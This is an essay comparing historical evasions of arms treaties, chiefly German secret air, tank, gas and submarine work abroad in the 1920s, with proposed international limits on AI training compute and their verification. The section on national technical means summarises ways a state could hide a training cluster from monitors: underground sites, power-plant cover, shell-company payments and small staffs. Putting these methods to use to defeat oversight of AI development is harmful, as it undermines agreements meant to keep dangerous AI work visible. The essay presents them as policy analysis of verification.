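# Evading arms treaties through foreign and disguised facilities, and the lessons for limits on AI compute

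## Evading an arms limit, and what a limit on AI compute would cover

After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to keep a military air force. From 1925, German pilots trained in secret at an airfield in Lipetsk, in the Soviet Union, where Allied inspectors had no right to go. A century later, Chinese companies that are barred from buying the best American AI chips can rent them instead. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), the Singapore firm Megaspeed International sells Chinese customers computing power from chips in Southeast Asian data centres, some of them in Malaysia.

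In both cases, somebody moved restricted work to a country where the people enforcing the restriction had little power. But the pilots had to travel with aircraft and instructors, and the Soviet government had to agree. An engineer in China can start a training run in Malaysia over the internet, and the Malaysian government may not know what the customer is computing. Germany had also signed a treaty, whereas China has not promised anyone to limit its computing power, and its companies are getting around an American rule.

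Researchers have drafted several international agreements that would limit the computing power used to train the most capable AI models. To judge whether such an agreement could hold, it helps a good deal to know how states evaded earlier arms limits and who caught them.

### Three ways round a limit

Circumvention means getting a result that a treaty forbids, whether by open breach, by concealment, or by placing the work where the treaty does not apply. The definition has to be this wide because some of the most useful evasions break no clause. A state can openly build what the treaty forbids and accept the dispute that follows, but if it wants to avoid the dispute, it has three main options.

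A state evading an arms limit can move the work abroad, which is called offshoring. The country that receives the work is the host state, whether or not its government knows about it. The evading state can also hide the work behind a legitimate civilian activity, as the Soviet Union did by running much of its biological weapons programme inside an organisation that made vaccines and medicines. Or it can buy what it needs through intermediaries, typically trading companies that order parts for one stated customer and ship them to another. Taking controlled goods out of the permitted supply chain in this way is called diversion. The network of the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan used diversion to supply Libya with centrifuges for enriching uranium.

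Each route hinders inspectors in a different way. Offshoring moves the work outside the territory they have the right to inspect. Cover works even on inspectors who enter the building, because the legitimate activity there, such as vaccine production, is real. Diversion falsifies the records that would have shown them where to look. Evaders also combine these routes, since smuggled chips need a data centre, and one in a third country with a plausible commercial owner is convenient.

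### How inspectors check a limit

Verification usually starts with a declaration, in which each state lists the sites and materials that the agreement covers. A listed site is a declared facility, and a site that should be listed but isn't is an undeclared facility. Inspectors visit declared sites and compare what they find with the list, which catches false entries but misses sites the state left out. Some treaties, including the Chemical Weapons Convention, therefore also allow challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to any site, declared or not, at the request of another party that suspects a violation.

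Material accountancy means comparing what a state produced or imported with what inspectors can count on site, so that a gap reveals diversion. Nuclear inspectors rely on it heavily. They can calculate how much plutonium a reactor of known power makes in a known time, and any missing kilograms need an explanation. For AI, inspectors could count both the chips and the computing done on them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight sets of proposals for checking AI agreements, cites figures from the research group Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the rest and leave about a million unexplained. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests adding up the computing that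 a data centre reports and comparing it with the total that power meters imply. If the meters show more, the operator has run something it did not declare.

National technical means are a state's own remote monitoring methods, such as satellites and signals interception, which need no consent from the state being observed. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) extends the term to everything a government can do without access to the suspect's territory: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. It also describes a way to evade each. A state can build its data centre underground and pump the heat into a large body of water, or place it inside a power plant, where heavy electricity use looks normal. It can pay through shell companies, and it can use older chips or make its own so that customs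 records show nothing unusual. It can also keep the staff small to limit the number of potential whistleblowers.

The last of these matters because informants are the tool closest to being ready. Baker and colleagues point out that whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need no new technology, but say it is unclear how effective either is. A whistleblower programme depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they stay, and interviews depend on how well those accomplices lie.

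### What compute is, and why training takes so much

Compute is the processing power used to train or run AI models. Training a model means adjusting billions of numbers inside it, a little at a time, until it predicts its training data well, and every adjustment costs arithmetic. One arithmetic operation on a computer is a FLOP (short for "floating-point operation"), and the size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. FLOP per second, or FLOP/s, is a speed. Proposals use both units, and they are easy to confuse. The relation between them is simple:

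total FLOP = number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds of running time

The H100 is an AI chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. It performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Wasil and colleagues estimate that the most powerful models of 2024 took about 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Assuming, reasonably, that a real run achieves half the chip's top speed, such a run needs roughly 2,300 H100s for a hundred days. Newer chips are faster, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same processing power. A hundred chips that are each four times as fast as an H100 count as 400 H100-equivalents.

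A frontier training run, meaning the computation that produces one of the most capable models of its time, needs chips with very fast memory and very fast links between them, because the chips divide the work and constantly pass results to one another. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts around the clock, all of which turns into heat that must be removed.

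Very few companies can make such chips. TSMC of Taiwan produces about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to the UN's *Verification of frontier AI* (2025). Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to its data centre, and that in the worst case governments could halt production. Neither measure would cover chips that already exist.

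Compute is also only a proxy for capability, which is what people worry about. Better algorithms extract more capability from the same number of FLOP, so a fixed cap protects less each year. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that the cap would have to keep falling to cover the same dangers. A smaller hidden site is enough to break a lower cap, and they expect the search for hidden sites to be the first part of verification to fail.

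### What the proposed agreements would limit

A compute agreement is an international agreement that limits or monitors large-scale AI computing. The fullest draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that regards superintelligent AI as a likely cause of human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. It would also ban some research into better algorithms.

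Three other proposals, all published in 2025, give numerical thresholds. They are a plan for a "pause button" by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by the physicist Anthony Aguirre. The table shows the thresholds from Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, with speeds converted into approximate numbers of H100s.

| Proposal | Bans training runs above | Licenses or monitors runs above | Bans clusters above | Licenses or monitors clusters above |
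|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | no figure | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | no figure | no figure | no figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (10,000 H100s) | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (100 H100s) |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s (100,000 H100s) | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (1,000 H100s) |

The caps on training differ by a factor of a thousand, which changes how many chips an evader has to hide. By the arithmetic above, a hundred-day run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes some 230,000 H100s, and one of 10²⁴ takes about 230. Scher and colleagues chose the low figure because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and they think setting the cap too high would be much worse than setting it too low. Their cap is below the compute used to train some models that anyone can already download. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1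 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴.

The limit of 16 chips is less extreme than it looks, because 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need only two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring starts. They would need around four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

Opinions differ on how soon anyone could check such rules. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get round the chip-based methods until much more research is done. Both judgements mainly concern computing at sites that inspectors know about. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared also give more attention to watching known chips than to finding hidden ones. Past evaders of arms treaties,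 however, mostly relied on hiding their activity.

As of early December 2026 no compute agreement is in force, and no government is close to signing one. In September President Trump rejected a slowdown of frontier AI development, and the executive who had proposed it conceded that a verifiable limit between the United States and China might not be achievable (Hsiao, *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*, 2026). Later that month the two countries agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). When Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted the technology to stay under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). They reached an understanding that humans should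 always take part in military decisions that use AI, but the American account of the meeting includes no limit on compute (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

### Treaties and export controls

Export controls are the only limits on compute with a record of enforcement, but they differ from a treaty in ways that affect what we can learn from them. A treaty binds the states that join it and can give inspectors the right to enter their territory. An export control is one country's law about its own goods and technology. It applies to those goods abroad through conditions on their sale, but the target country has not agreed to it and has no duty to allow inspections.

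The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Until recently the rules mostly covered physical chips, so Chinese companies could rent access abroad to chips they could not import. A new rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives its purpose as stopping anyone from circumventing existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes the details. A seller now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under an American arms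 embargo. The rule also extends licensing to chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

That set amount is 12 million units of "total processing performance", an American measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores just under 16,000, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. A data centre just below it could perform roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a hundred days, three times the cap Scher and colleagues want. The American rule governs who gets the chips and was never meant to stop a run of that size. American companies may train models as large as they like.

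The enforcement record shows how chips and customers get past a rule, and how long officials take to notice. It is much weaker evidence of how a government behaves once it has signed a limit and let inspectors in. The record also depends on politics in Washington. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 on suspicion that it was diverting Nvidia chips to China. In November 2026, ABC News reported, Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on the company to avoid a "blow up" in relations with Beijing.

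## German air, tank and gas bases in the Soviet Union, 1922–1933

The Treaty of Versailles, which limited Germany's military, took effect on 10 January 1920, and for seven years Allied officers worked inside the country to check that the government carried out the military terms. During those years the German army, the Reichswehr, arranged to train pilots and tank crews in the Soviet Union and to test aircraft, tanks and poison gas there. The bases ran until 1933, more than six years after the inspectors left Germany.

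### What the treaty prohibited

*Part V of the Versailles Treaty* (1919), reproduced by the Harvard Law School Library, capped the German army at 100,000 men, including at most 4,000 officers. Germany could have no air force or General Staff. Article 171 prohibited it from making or importing poison gas, armoured cars or tanks. Permitted arms could come only from factories the Allies had approved, and Article 170 banned importing war material or making it for foreign customers.

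The drafters also expected Germany to try moving military work abroad. In Article 179, Germany agreed not to send any military, naval or air mission to a foreign country, and to take measures to stop its citizens from leaving to join a foreign force or give military instruction abroad. The Allies promised in return not to employ Germans as instructors. The Soviet government made no such promise. The Allies had not invited it to the peace conference, and it opposed the whole settlement.

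It is less clear whether manufacture abroad broke the treaty, because the ban on gas and tanks reads most naturally as applying only inside Germany. In *Disarmament in Perspective*, a study for the American arms control agency, Burns and Urquidi (1968) consider a private firm making forbidden weapons in another country a "legal" way round the treaty, even if the army subsidised it. But Article 179 plainly covered a flying school with German officers as instructors. The Russian programme was therefore partly outside the treaty and partly in breach of it, and the army hid all of it.

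### From a secret envoy to the Rapallo treaty

General Hans von Seeckt, who commanded the German army from 1920 to 1926, wanted a place where banned industries could keep operating out of the Allies' sight. His first envoy to Moscow was Enver Pasha, a former Ottoman war minister then hiding in Germany because of his part in the mass killing of Armenians. According to historian Ian Ona Johnson's *Sowing the Wind*, published by War on the Rocks, Enver's plane crash-landed in Lithuania in 1919 while he was carrying German military papers that might have led Britain and France to demand an occupation. A junior German officer broke him out of detention. Enver reached Moscow the following year and met Leon Trotsky, the head of the Red Army. Germany and Soviet Russia both wanted to be rid of Poland, which held land each had lost.

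In 1921 the Reichswehr set up a secret office, Sondergruppe Russland (Special Group Russia), to find German firms willing to work in the Soviet Union and to help them negotiate. The usual contract was a concession, under which a foreign company leased and ran a Soviet factory, mine or farm and shared the profit with the state. Lenin signed the first one with a German firm in July 1921. Over the next twelve years, the Red Army's negotiators worked on 255 concessions or technical aid agreements with German companies (Johnson, *The Road to Worldwide Conflagration*, 2024). This ordinary business made it hard to tell engineers bound for secret projects from the rest.

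The army paid its share from "black funds" hidden from its own government. On 15 March 1922, through Sondergruppe Russland, it signed a preliminary contract with the aircraft maker Junkers, which was to build planes in the Soviet Union. The factory stood at Fili, outside Moscow. The army also put money into Bersol, a complex of chemical weapons laboratories and factories near Samara on the Volga.

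A month after the Junkers contract, on 16 April 1922, Germany and Soviet Russia signed the Treaty of Rapallo, which restored diplomatic relations and encouraged trade. Rumours of a secret military annex started almost at once. A newspaper in Riga printed what it said was the text, and the London *Times* reprinted it on 6 May. Both governments denied that the annex existed, and the German documents released after 1945 contained no trace of it. In *German-Soviet Military Relations in the Era of Rapallo*, Hale (1989) accepts that there was no annex but argues that the army helped to bring the treaty about. Seeckt's officers had told some ministers and diplomats what they wanted, and several of them then took part in the negotiations, though Hale calls this evidence circumstantial. The treaty did help the army, because industrialists had been slow to invest in Russia without their government's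 backing.

Accounts differ on how much the German government knew. In September 1922 Seeckt wrote that its participation, and even its official knowledge, "must be entirely excluded". Johnson describes the government as largely ignorant of the work. Burns and Urquidi cite research which found that the leading members of every cabinet in the 1920s had at least a general idea of it, and that some actively helped. The two accounts may be closer than they look, because Seeckt ruled out official knowledge and a minister could still know a good deal unofficially.

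Seeckt had hoped that the Russian factories would supply the German army in a war with France, but most of the ventures failed in a country that civil war had left poor and chaotic. Fili became one of the most productive aircraft plants in the Soviet Union, yet it disappointed both partners and lost Junkers a great deal of money. From 1924 the two armies put more of their effort into training and testing, which needed far less from the Soviet economy than factories did.

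### The flying school at Lipetsk

In 1924 Seeckt sent a small team of former air force officers under Martin Fiebig to help reorganise the Red Army's flight schools. Later that year the Soviets offered the Germans the use of an airfield near Lipetsk, about 500 kilometres south-east of Moscow, and in 1925 the Reichswehr agreed to lease it.

*Lipetsk, the hidden German flying school*, Junge's page on a website about the Dutch aircraft maker Fokker, gives the most detailed account of how the school got its first fighters, though it is less reliable than the archival histories. In September 1923 three former German officers in plain clothes called on Anthony Fokker and ordered fighters, including 50 of the new D.XIII, on behalf of the industrialist Hugo Stinnes. They told him the planes were for a Stinnes subsidiary in Argentina, but the German army wanted them in case of fighting over the Ruhr,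 the industrial region that French and Belgian troops had occupied that January. When the crisis passed, the army owned 50 fighters that it could not lawfully keep in Germany. On 28 May 1925 a Stinnes freighter left Stettin for Leningrad with all 50 in crates, and the Soviet air force moved them to Lipetsk by rail. The sea route avoided Poland, where the authorities might well have looked inside the crates.

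At Lipetsk the Germans called themselves a scientific testing institute for aircraft. They wore civilian clothes or Soviet uniforms without badges of rank, and posed as tourists or employees of private companies.

Figures for the school vary widely, partly because they count different people. *Sowing the Wind*, which draws on Russian and German archives, puts nearly 1,000 Germans at Lipetsk over the life of the base, including observers, mechanics and engineers as well as pilots. Junge gives a permanent staff of about seventy and a target of ten new fighter pilots a year. At that rate, the school would have trained about 80 new pilots between 1925 and 1933, in addition to the wartime pilots who came to refresh their skills. The archival total is more reliable than the target. The two figures are compatible, and neither supports the idea that Lipetsk trained a thousand pilots.

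Testing aircraft at the base may have mattered as much as training people there. Johnson finds that six of Germany's seven remaining aircraft manufacturers signed contracts to develop prototypes for testing at the base, though he wrote in an earlier article that all seven sent planes there. Most of these aircraft violated the treaty. The Soviet air force had full access to them, and its pilots flew them. The lease also required the Germans to train Soviet officers and mechanics. When the Soviets wanted more than they were getting, they stole the blueprints. The Germans picked up ideas about paratroops and dive bombers from the Red Air Force.

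### Tanks at Kama and gas at Tomka

The Kama tank school was at Kazan, about 800 kilometres east of Moscow. Johnson dates its opening to 1927, but the participant's memoir he cites covers 1929 to 1933, so regular teaching may have started later. Its summer courses taught more than 200 German and Soviet students to drive, command and maintain armoured vehicles. The Red Army used the code name TEKO for the school in its papers. Krupp, Daimler, Rheinmetall and M.A.N. sent engineers, who tested and reworked designs that their firms could not openly develop at home.

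The Soviet gains from Kama are unusually well documented because M. I. Gryaznov, the Red Army's head of mechanisation, listed them for the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee. The T-28 tank had a suspension taken from Krupp, and several models had copied German welding, gun sights and observation devices. The Germans in turn took the T-28's three-man turret, which let a crew fire much faster and gave the commander better control.

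A separate contract of August 1926 covered gas warfare. The first tests took place that autumn at Podosinki, on the edge of Moscow. The German chemists travelled as staff of a Society for Agricultural Products, a reasonable cover because their work involved spraying chemicals from aircraft. They were studying, among other things, whether bombers could blanket a city with gas. Some test runs were inaccurate enough to be worrying so close to Moscow, and the partners moved the work to a larger, purpose-built site in the Saratov region, code-named Tomka.

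For Germany, the main result of the gas experiments was to convince the army's leaders that gas did not suit the fast-moving warfare they were planning. The Soviet Union gained more. Yakov Fishman, who ran its chemical weapons programme, hired scientists and firms that the treaty had driven underground, with the German army's help. By 1931 Germans were managing about half of Soviet chemical weapons production.

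Overall, the Soviet Union may have gained more from the relationship than Germany did, which would have given it good reason to keep the bases secret. Johnson estimates that by the eve of the Second World War most Soviet tank and chemical weapons production depended on factories that German firms had built, managed or equipped. Soviet factories made 26 tanks in 1928 and 3,121 in 1932, though forced industrialisation explains much of that rise.

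### What the inspectors could see

The Allies divided inspection among three Inter-Allied Control Commissions, for the army, the navy and aviation. The military commission had strong rights on paper. The German government had to tell it where the arms depots and factories were and give it any document it judged necessary. The commission also took delivery of surplus weapons and supervised their destruction, but it had no power to punish anyone. If a factory manager shut the gate, it had to ask its superiors in Paris to put pressure on the German government.

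The military commission had 337 officers and about 700 other ranks, according to its president, General Nollet. One of its British members, General Morgan, thought the commissions were far too small for the job, and Burns and Urquidi agree. The German liaison officers who were supposed to arrange visits often obstructed them. Some failed to turn up, which gave the officer in charge of a barracks an excuse to refuse entry. Others warned that a crowd might attack the inspectors, and crowds stoned Allied vehicles twice in the autumn of 1922. Civilian industry also made inspection difficult, because nitrogen compounds were used to make both fertiliser and gunpowder, and sporting rifles were made on practically the same machines as military ones.

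The commissions still found many violations. In 1920 the air inspectors discovered that four factories had built or were building 57 civil aircraft without permission. Inspection almost stopped in January 1923, when French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr over unpaid reparations and the Germans refused to work with officers from those countries. A general inspection began in September 1924, with nearly 800 visits in six weeks. The inspectors reported that the army had revived the forbidden General Staff under another name and was training short-term recruits to build up a reserve beyond the 100,000 men allowed. They also found that many arms factories had never converted to civilian work.

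The inspectors were good at finding violations inside Germany, but the Allies at first knew nothing of the German collaboration with the Soviet Union, which started in 1921 and came to light only in 1926. Burns and Urquidi give this account themselves, yet they conclude that the inspectors caught every significant breach. They based that conclusion on a comparison of the commissions' findings with captured German documents, and they caution that people who violate treaties may not write documents for historians to find.

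Two rules kept Allied inspectors from the bases. The Soviet Union was outside the treaty, so they had no right to enter Lipetsk. Within Germany, Article 203 put the control commissions in charge only of clauses with a deadline, such as the order to cut the army to 100,000 men by March 1920. The bans on arms exports, on tanks and gas, and on military missions abroad were permanent, so they had no deadline. In theory some other Allied body, and eventually the League of Nations, would monitor these bans, but the treaty did not say clearly which body was responsible. The ban on military missions abroad, the one clause written to stop offshoring, therefore had no inspectors to enforce it.

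The air inspectors also left early. In May 1922, seven weeks after the army signed its contract with Junkers, the Allies dissolved the aeronautical commission because Germany had met the air terms. The smaller committee that replaced it needed German permission for most of its inspections and closed in August 1926. Yet much of the evidence was in Germany, where manufacturers were building banned prototypes and a freighter had loaded 50 fighters. Inspectors with the right to follow contracts and shipments abroad could have found evidence.

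### The leak of December 1926

Junkers, which had lost a lot of money at Fili, exposed the programme at the start of December 1926 by sending prominent members of the Reichstag, the German parliament, a memorandum on its work in the Soviet Union. On 3 December the *Manchester Guardian* ran the story under a headline that began "Cargoes of Munitions from Russia to Germany!" The cargoes were weapons being shipped from German-funded plants in Russia to the Reichswehr. On 16 December the Social Democrat Philipp Scheidemann described the affair to the full Reichstag, and the government fell to a vote of no confidence.

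The Allies ended inspection anyway. On 11 December, eight days after the headline, their leaders met in Geneva and announced that the military commission would leave Germany. It was dissolved on 31 January 1927, with a dispute over fortresses on the eastern border still unresolved. In its final report, the commission wrote that Germany "has never disarmed, has never had the intention of disarming". Supervision passed to the League of Nations, which never inspected Germany and was never asked to by any government.

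In the Nanovic Institute's *5 Questions with Ian Ona Johnson* (2022), Johnson says he was surprised in his research by how much people knew at the time and how little anyone did about it. His explanation is mostly political. British leaders saw Germany as a future partner and wanted the commission out, American policymakers were indifferent, and British and American firms hoped for business in both Germany and the Soviet Union. France saw a future enemy in Germany but could not act alone. The occupation of the Ruhr had shown the risks of sanctions by dividing the Allies and shutting down inspection for most of two years.

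The German and Soviet governments paused the cooperation after the scandal. A second set of revelations, about the German navy's secret funds, followed in early 1928, and the Allies again did nothing. Stalin and the German foreign minister, Gustav Stresemann, who had won the Nobel Peace Prize for reconciliation with France, then allowed the work to resume and grow. In April 1928 the French marshal Ferdinand Foch, who headed the Allies' military committee, protested that a German general and two officers had attended a ski championship in the demilitarised zone near the French border. The British representative refused to join the protest, on the ground that disarmament was now the League of Nations' responsibility.

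By 1931 hundreds of people worked at the three main bases, and thousands more German engineers and scientists worked elsewhere in the Soviet Union. Hitler took power in January 1933, and his government closed most of the bases after one more season of training. He disliked the Soviet connection and felt confident enough to train and test in Germany. In March 1935 he announced that Germany would no longer observe the limits on its air force and army.

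### What the bases were worth

Johnson makes the largest claim for the bases' importance. He told the University of Notre Dame in 2021 that without them Germany "wouldn't have had modern tanks or planes at all", and that almost every tank it had at the start of the war was based on engineering done in the Soviet Union. Burns and Urquidi reached nearly the opposite conclusion half a century earlier. They thought the illegal work of 1920 to 1932 added little to German strength, which grew mainly because the army chose and trained its lawful 100,000 men so well. They also thought Germany had not stepped up its evasions after the inspectors left.

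The archives contradict them on that last point, since they show that Lipetsk expanded massively in 1927. They wrote before the Soviet archives opened, and they left the details of the Russian collaboration outside their study. Still, they were measuring the forces Germany had before Hitler, and the bases did add little to those. A school that taught some 200 tank students, many of them Soviet, could not supply enough trained men for an army that grew to nearly four million by 1939.

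The bases produced knowledge, in the form of tested prototypes and officers who could teach others. This cost little because the Reichswehr built only a few machines of each type and left mass production for later. When Hitler ordered rearmament, firms could start from designs that had already been tested. Without the bases, German designers could still have begun work in 1933, so Johnson goes too far in claiming that Germany would have had no modern tanks or planes at all. But they would have started years behind, and German rearmament depended on speed.

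When German troops marched into the demilitarised Rhineland in 1936, the chief of the French General Staff told his government that the army might be able to respond in roughly a year, with proper investment. Johnson attributes that weakness largely to Germany's secret work in the Soviet Union. But by then Hitler had been rearming on German soil for three years, and France had cut its army by a tenth in the first of those years.

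## German submarine design in the Netherlands, Spain and Finland

The German army went to the Soviet Union because it needed airfields and testing grounds that nobody would inspect. The navy had a different problem. Versailles prohibited it from having any submarines, and Germany would soon lose the knowledge of how to build them if the men who had designed the wartime boats moved into other work. Rössler (1997), in *Die deutschen Uboot-Konstruktionsbüros*, a history of the country's submarine design offices, found that the navy and the shipyards had closed all of the offices by the middle of 1919, and that a large part of their papers was gone.

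Work for foreign customers preserved German skill in submarine design. In July 1919 Ulrich Blum, a former adviser to the navy's submarine inspectorate, proposed that the arms maker Krupp open a design office at its Kiel shipyard, Germaniawerft, and sell submarine plans abroad through middlemen. Krupp was not yet interested but kept its submarine designers. In 1920 the navy let Germaniawerft and another yard, Vulcan, sell Japan the plans of two wartime boats, and several of their designers went to Japan to advise. In 1921 Argentina hired Karl Bartenbach, who had commanded the submarine flotillas in Flanders, along with two naval engineers. That December Bartenbach told Blum that Argentina wanted to build submarines to German plans. The ten-boat project fell through, but it had prompted the navy to ask the shipyards to bid jointly for such work.

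### A Dutch company with German owners

In July 1922 the shipyards Germaniawerft, Vulcan and AG Weser founded Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw (Dutch for "engineering office for shipbuilding"), or IvS. Blum became its commercial director and Hans Techel its technical director. Techel had taken over submarine design at Germaniawerft in 1907, and most of the first staff came from his old office.

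The company had a Dutch name to get round the treaty, but it had no Dutch office for three years because the government in The Hague refused to register a firm with German managers. The designers stayed in Kiel, which was risky because the Allies held that the ban on building submarines in Germany also covered designing them. The Dutch refusal was the most effective obstacle anyone put in the company's way, but a lawyer in The Hague, Blaupot ten Cate, overcame it by registering the company in his own name. In the summer of 1925 nine designers and engineers and a secretary moved into an office building in the city, and Techel joined them the following February.

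The navy bought into IvS at about the same time. On 1 July 1925 it set up a Berlin company called Mentor Bilanz, which supposedly audited accounts and gave financial advice. A former submarine commander ran it from the building that housed the navy's weapons department. Mentor Bilanz held 28% of IvS and the three shipyards held 24% each, so the German navy was the largest shareholder in this Dutch engineering firm. The navy also spent a million Reichsmarks supporting the firm's first big order, two submarines that a Dutch yard built for Turkey.

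IvS had real customers, including Spain, Sweden and the Soviet Union, according to Melkko (1976), in *Sukellusvene Vesikko*, a history of a Finnish submarine. Finland chose it to design new submarines and supervise their construction because Finland had no experience of its own and Germany had a great deal. In 1933 Germany was eager for Estonia to order two submarines from IvS, but seventeen manufacturers from seven countries were interested, and Estonia chose the British firm Vickers-Armstrongs, according to Ilmjärv (2007), in *Faced with an Alternative*.

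The navy saw these orders as more than trade. An outline of one of its internal histories, published by the Nuremberg Trials Project, lists the dealings with Japan, Turkey, Argentina and Finland under the heading "Preparation for re-establishing the German U-boat arm since 1920".

### Captain Lohmann's fund

The million Reichsmarks came from a secret fund under Captain Walter Lohmann, head of the navy's transport division. According to the CIA study *The Lohmann Affair*, the fund began with at least $25 million from the sale of German warships and submarines that the Allies had ordered scrapped. The navy later added about $2.5 million that parliament had voted during the Ruhr crisis, and some smaller sums. Lohmann took control of the money in early 1923. He chose its only auditor, who had no authority to question what the money was for.

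In early 1926 the German navy considered which types of submarine it could start building at once if war came. It settled on three designs from 1917 and 1918, but hardly any drawings of one of them, the UG, had survived. The navy therefore asked IvS to design the type afresh and to test the design by having a boat built in a friendly country. Lohmann and Captain Wilhelm Canaris, later the head of German military intelligence, arranged for the industrialist Horacio Echevarrieta to build it in Cádiz. Rössler describes the partnership as very expensive. The design changed several times, and the boat grew by about 100 cubic metres. It gave German technicians a modern submarine to work on, with torpedo tubes designed to suppress the large air bubble that usually gave away a submarine's position when it fired. The boat, known as E 1, was the forerunner of the German Type IA. The navy later built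 two boats of that type, U 25 and U 26.

Lohmann also subsidised the aircraft makers Heinkel, Dornier and Rohrbach, and in 1926 he bought the Casper Aircraft Company to test "commercial" planes that closely resembled foreign fighters and bombers. The fund supported Severa, a flying service that taught a dozen young naval officers a year to fly. Lohmann's other projects included secret motor torpedo boats and subsidies to yachting associations.

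As the fund ran down, Lohmann tried to refill it by going into business. One company was meant to raise sunken ships by freezing the water around them, and another to make motor fuel from potatoes. The Berliner Bacon Company was meant to take the British bacon market from the Danes, using refrigerated ships that could carry troops in wartime. The bacon company was bankrupt by mid-1927.

### The film company

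Lohmann's support for Phoebus, the third-largest film producer in Germany, brought him down. He began subsidising it in 1924 on condition that it made patriotic films, and hoped to use its foreign offices for spying in countries where Germany could not have a naval attaché. He also had private reasons. One of the directors was a close friend, and the company paid another friend, Else Ektimov, 1,000 marks a month for no work. Phoebus had a capital of about $1 million and received more than $2.5 million from Lohmann in three years. His superiors knew of one grant out of five. For two of the loans, in 1927, he simply signed a state guarantee in the name of the Reich.

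Kurd Wenkel, a financial writer at the *Berliner Tageblatt*, was following the film industry's troubles and by mid-July 1927 suspected that somebody in the government was keeping Phoebus in business. He then met Isenburg, a former director who had resigned in disgust the year before and knew about the loans. Wenkel checked the story independently and published it on 8 and 9 August. His source, like that of the Junkers memorandum eight months earlier, was a businessman with a grievance.

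Wenkel never found out about the submarines. The articles presented the affair as an attempt by the navy to strengthen the political right, and mentioned a subsidy to a boatyard only as help for a useful industry. Wenkel also named the Berliner Bankverein, a bank in which Lohmann had bought a controlling interest and through which most of the secret money passed. The bank's private shareholders were already angry about their losses, but nobody followed up on this detail, which could have revealed much more.

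The cabinet put pressure on the newspaper, and Chancellor Wilhelm Marx spoke to the party leaders to keep them quiet. The government had to ask parliament for money to cover the Phoebus loans, so it announced beforehand that the defence minister, Otto Gessler, and the head of the navy, Admiral Hans Zenker, would resign. In the debate only one deputy, the Communist Ernst Schneller, accused the navy of breaking the treaty. He correctly said that Lohmann had been involved in building submarines in Spain, but also claimed that Germany's former enemies were helping in order to prepare a capitalist attack on the Soviet Union. The serious German papers did not print the charge, and the French news agency Havas reported it without comment.

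By early 1928, anyone who read the agency reports could have known about the Spanish boat. The CIA study found no sign in the German Foreign Ministry's files that a British or French diplomat had raised the affair. According to the study, it is more likely that London and Paris chose to ignore the matter than that their intelligence services missed it.

Lohmann's pension was reduced, but he was not tried, because a court martial might have exposed the rest of the secret work. The navy closed the transport division's operations and, in April 1928, Mentor Bilanz, although the latter had not been exposed. Its staff continued the same work and that autumn became an "engineering office for business and technology", IGEWIT, on one floor of a Berlin office block that also housed a lawyer, a property company and a dealer in calculating machines.

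Before the affair, Lohmann had run some secret projects without telling even the head of the navy. Afterwards, a commission of the heads of the army and navy, the finance minister and the president of the national audit office had to approve every one. Prosecutors at Nuremberg read out the chapter headings of a naval history, which describe the years from 1928 as a period of planned rearmament with the government's tacit approval, still hidden from parliament (transcript on the history website PHDN). The scandal had ended the waste and improved the programme's management, and secret spending rose from $1.7 million in 1928 to $5.25 million in 1933.

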